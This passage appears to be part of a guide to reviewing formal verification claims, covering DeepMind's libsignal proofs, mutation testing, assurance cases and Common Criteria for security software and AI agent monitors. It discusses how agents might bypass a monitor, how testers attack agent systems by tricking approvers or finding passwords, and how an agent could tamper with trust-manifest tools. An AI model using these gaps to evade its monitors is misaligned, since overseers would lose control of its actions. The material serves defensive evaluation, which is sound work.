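DeepMind verified a version of libsignal compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, running on Linux, with a little extra code around it. Many phones have Arm processors, but iPhones don't run Linux, and an Android app contains its own build of the library. Ordinary users have no practical way to check whether the bytes on their phone match the verified ones. Signal could publish that comparison, or somebody could redo the proof for the builds people install.

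Verified programs also change, so users should ask which release the proof covers and what happens to the proof at the next release. Signal reruns an earlier set of proofs, developed with Cryspen, every time a developer submits a change (iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*). This is good practice, provided that the build checks the modules that matter, which Cryspen's build did not always do for libcrux.

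### Breaking the code on purpose

A reviewer can deliberately introduce errors into the program and check whether the proof still succeeds, which is the test that exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification. For an agent monitor, useful changes include removing one check, swapping two fields, or making the monitor refuse everything.

When a reviewer deliberately damages a program to test its proof, a proof that fails is harder to interpret than one that still goes through. A proof about exact machine code will fail after any change to the code, even a harmless one. A proof can also fail only because the solver ran out of time. The reviewer can therefore make a harmless change as well and see whether the prototype's tools can repair the proof. A proof that the damaged program lacks the property is better still.

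DeepMind's team put two old bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into a separate copy of the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the damaged version was insecure. The specification therefore excludes at least these two real faults, which is much better evidence than a proof that merely stopped working.

Still, two bugs is a small sample. If a specification would miss a fraction m of all serious bugs, the chance that it catches n randomly chosen bugs in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With n = 2, even a specification that misses 77% of bugs has about a 5% chance of catching both, because 0.23² ≈ 0.05. With n = 72, a specification has at least a 5% chance of catching them all only if it misses no more than about 4% of bugs. In any case, nobody chose the two bugs at random. A test on twenty more bugs picked by outsiders would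 be informative.

*FCP* (2026) describes a system for checking AI-written code against formal versions of its requirements. The researchers planted 72 bugs, and running the programs on a large but limited set of calls exposed all but one. The proof stage exposed the last bug, which was in a program that limits how often users may make requests and appeared only after six calls in a row.

The same experiment also shows that planted bugs can't reveal a mistake shared by the specification and the code. In a task about gift cards, both formal versions of the requirements contained the same misreading, the AI models' code matched it, and all the proofs succeeded. Planting a bug in that code would have made the proofs fail, so the check would have appeared to be working. Correcting the code would have exposed the problem, because the correct version would have failed too, but nobody tries that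 unless they already suspect the specification.

### Testing the edges and attacking the whole

Interface code deserves more testing per line than anything else in a verified system, because so many of the known faults were there. A reviewer can send it line breaks, duplicate messages and oversized files, and cut the connection halfway through a request. The reviewer can also make the monitor refuse a request, then check that the request had no effect.

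For an agent framework, the most valuable test is of effect exclusivity. The monitor's log can't show actions that bypassed the monitor, which was the weakness in Moon and Varshney's test of their compiled code. The evaluator should therefore use the operating system to record file changes and network connections during a session, then check that each one matches an action the monitor permitted in that session. One unmatched entry refutes effect exclusivity for that set-up. Finding none in a thousand sessions is encouraging, but an agent could still bypass the monitor in a later one.

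Testers should be able to attack the whole system with only the constraints that real attackers face. They may use the tools that the policy allows, trick the person who approves requests, or look for a password on the disk. They should also have time to adapt their attacks, since fixed attacks make most defences look stronger than they are.

If the theorem H₁ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ → P is true of the model but an attack makes the property P false in the real system, then either at least one assumption H is false there or the model differs from the system in a way that nobody listed. The authors should be able to name the assumption that failed. If they can't, their list is incomplete, which is more worrying than the attack itself because other omissions are likely. For example, someone who installs spyware on a phone and reads messages off the screen has successfully attacked Signal, but the last row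 of the table of assumptions already covers this.

### Would something simpler do?

Papers usually compare a prototype with an unprotected system, which makes almost any defense look good. A fairer baseline is a simple monitor that a competent programmer could write and test in the same time. Shivakumar and colleagues included such a monitor, and it stopped the same fixed attacks as Agenra, so any advantage from Agenra's proofs must lie in situations the test didn't cover. An evaluator could look for these by running both monitors on millions of random request sequences and examining every disagreement. Sometimes the best baseline is even simpler, such as an agent without the dangerous tool.

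For Signal, the baseline for comparison is libsignal before DeepMind's work, with its existing tests, audits and partial proofs. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, so the work added to what is known about the code but didn't improve the code itself. DeepMind did the work for free as a research project and hasn't disclosed what it cost. The analysis took four weeks, but UA.News reports that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made it faster, so that time may not be typical of other software.

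The last step is to compare the verified system's features with what the user needs. Every feature requires more proof. *SafeJIT* started with about 45 lines of proof per line of C, and had 75 after the developers added optimisations to make it faster. A reviewer should therefore expect some features to be missing, and should mainly check whether the paper lists them and whether users will add them themselves within a week. Someone who wants Signal for group conversations or backups should look for theorems about those features, because proofs about the initial connection and the ratchet may not cover them.

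### What Common Criteria keeps apart

Buyers of security products faced a similar problem long before AI agents. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The standard separates how much of a product the laboratory examined from how thoroughly it did so, a distinction that the word "verified" obscures.

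The developer sets the scope of the evaluation in a document called the security target. It defines the target of evaluation, which may be a whole product or a small part of one, along with the threats, the assumptions about the surroundings and the security functions. A separate scale rates how thorough the evaluation is. Its seven evaluation assurance levels range from EAL1, which requires little more than functional testing, to EAL7, which requires formal methods in the design. A higher level means that the evaluators had more evidence about the target. They also test it against more capable attackers as the level rises, from basic ability at EAL2 to high ability at EAL6 and EAL7. A higher level doesn't mean that the target is larger or has more security functions.

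Windows 2000 is the best-known example. In 2002 it was certified at EAL4, a respectable level for a commercial operating system, against requirements that assumed a well-managed and non-hostile community of users. The certification was accurate, but it did not cover the hostile users a company could face once it connected its computers to the internet.

In principle, somebody could evaluate the toy guard at EAL7, with a five-character string comparison as the target, while the product as a whole might struggle to reach EAL2. Researchers can make the same distinction without a certificate by reporting scope and thoroughness in separate sentences. The scope of DeepMind's work was the initial key exchange and the ratchet in one build of libsignal. Its thoroughness was about as high as current methods allow, with machine-checked proofs down to the processor's instructions.

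### From a proof to a claim about the system

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has an important property, with evidence attached to each part. Engineers use such cases for railways, medical devices and nuclear plants. A reviewer can use one to see how much of a system-level claim depends on a proof and how much on other things.

Take the better version of the folder guard, where resolve(p) is the file that a path p reaches and W is the set of files in /work. The claim at the top of the case is that the agent never deletes a file outside W. Three smaller claims support it:

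- C1: Whenever the agent deletes a file, the guard has passed on a path p for that deletion.
- C2: The guard passes on p only if resolve(p) ∈ W.
- C3: The file that the operating system deletes for p is resolve(p).

Suppose the agent deletes a file f. By C1, the guard passed on some path p. By C3, f = resolve(p), and by C2, resolve(p) ∈ W. So f is in W, and the top claim follows.

The machine-checked proof supports only C2. The evidence for C1 could be that the agent's account lacks permission to delete files, plus the recording test for effect exclusivity. C3 needs tests of how the operating system treats links, and some way to stop other programs from swapping folders at the wrong moment. If the evidence for any of these claims is weak, so is the evidence for the top claim. The arithmetic about ten assumptions and one proof shows how quickly such weaknesses add up.

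One weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it want it to succeed, so they naturally collect evidence that supports each claim. A reviewer should therefore ask, for each claim, what they would have seen if it were false and whether they looked. If C1 were false, for example, the operating system's record might show a deletion that is missing from the guard's log. If nobody kept such a record, there is no evidence for C1.

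### What authors should publish

Kobeissi recommends three practices, none involving new mathematics, to close the gap between what projects claim and what they have verified. Developers should systematically document which parts have proofs, run the proofs automatically in their normal builds, and tell users clearly what the proofs cover.

Several papers from 2026 give examples of this. *Verified Pauli-Product Measurement Compilation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026), about software for quantum computers, has a table that lists trusted and verified components on separate sides. The parser and the programs that propose optimisations are on the trusted side, although the software accepts a proposal only after the verified components have checked it. Each standard build also checks that 1,476 theorems depend on no axioms beyond the usual three. Such a table takes up a third of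 a page and would have answered most of the questions people asked about libcrux.

Philipp goes further with a trust manifest, a file that lists every unproved statement, every trusted parser and every piece of code that prints a result, with a justification for each. A program compares the manifest with the code and stops the build if they differ, so the list can't go out of date unnoticed. No one outside the system that produces the manifests signs them yet, and a determined agent could still tamper with the tools.

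For larger projects, a picture may work better than a list. Tegmark presents a map of the functions in the cryptographic library `curve25519-dalek`, in which colours or labels can show which functions have proofs and which depend on unproved ones.

The date of the last proof check also matters. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) states that its Lean check refers to an archived run, and that nobody reran Lean while preparing the manuscript. It also describes its theorems as proofs relative to Lean's standard foundations, "not claims of axiom-free verification". Few readers would have noticed if these statements had been left out, but they let an evaluator see exactly what remains to be done.

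### Wording that matches the proof

Experts are used to an odd mixture of strong and weak language about proofs. Murray and van Oorschot found that one paper on seL4 referred both to guarantees from "a strong machine-checked theorem" and to a statement that was not "iron-clad". They also quote a workshop report that says formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)", where the part in parentheses is a qualification that removes most of the guarantee. They remark that engineers use plenty of mathematics to design bridges, but nobody calls a bridge "formally verified".

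It is easy to do better, mostly by naming the object of the proof and putting the largest assumption in the same sentence. For an agent monitor, accurate claims at the three levels might read as follows:

- Model-level: "We prove in Lean that, in our model of the monitor, no sequence of requests leads to an action that the policy forbids. We have not proved that our Python program matches the model."
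- Code-level: "We prove in Lean that the monitor's decision function, in release 1.2, approves only requests that the policy permits. The parser and the code that runs the tools have no proofs. We tested them for 200 hours and found four faults, which we fixed."
- System-level: "In the configuration we describe, two outside testers spent three weeks trying to make the agent delete a file outside /work and failed. Our argument that it cannot do so combines a proof about the monitor with tests of everything else, and it assumes that the administrator gives the agent no other access to the disk."

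The system-level claim is a report of what people tried, because no theorem can settle it. For Signal, a fair sentence would be: "AI agents proved that one compiled version of Signal's library has security properties that human experts reviewed, assuming that the low-level cryptography and the description of the processor are right." This is too long for a headline, but the headline in Newzroom dot Africa is both short and accurate.

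### Accepting, revising or rejecting a paper

A small verified core, unproved interface code, and missing features are not reasons to reject a paper, because prototypes exist to test ideas. A reviewer can accept a paper if the theorem supports the abstract's claims at the level the abstract implies, the proofs rebuild without hidden gaps, and the assumptions are listed where readers will find them. Moon and Varshney's paper on Containment Verification does well by this standard because it states that its theorem does not cover the running Python code.

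A reviewer should ask for revision when the work is sound but the description isn't, or when a reader can't tell whether they are. McCann should make clear whether the tests of Mashin used the real runtime, and should not use the name gov_safe to imply more than its definition requires. Zhang should not call PunkGo's kernel "verified" while leaving its verification to future work. A reviewer can also ask for experiments, such as introducing ten deliberate faults, comparing the prototype with a hand-written monitor, or recording everything the agent does.

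Reviewers can now also ask for more proof. A request to strengthen a theorem used to mean months of extra work, so it was close to a rejection. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a project in which Sergey, with help from Claude, verified part of the smart-contract language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimate of five to six months without AI. Some proofs would still take too long, but a paper that gives this as a reason for omitting one should explain why.

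Rejection makes sense when a paper's central claim is unsupported. The main theorem might depend on an unproved step that the authors didn't disclose, or on assumptions that contradict each other. The specification might be one that a monitor could satisfy by refusing everything, with no evidence in the paper that the prototype's monitor does anything useful. The paper's whole contribution might be the security of the program used in the experiments, while the proof is about a model with no demonstrated connection to that program. Rejection also makes sense when authors refuse to let anyone check their proofs, because reviewers then have only the authors' word that a machine checked them.

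A paper can deserve acceptance even if nobody should install its prototype yet, so a prospective user has to decide separately whether to install it. If the user can't say who ensures each assumption on the list, it is sensible to treat the system as unverified, keep the sandbox and the backups, and try it first on files that don't matter.
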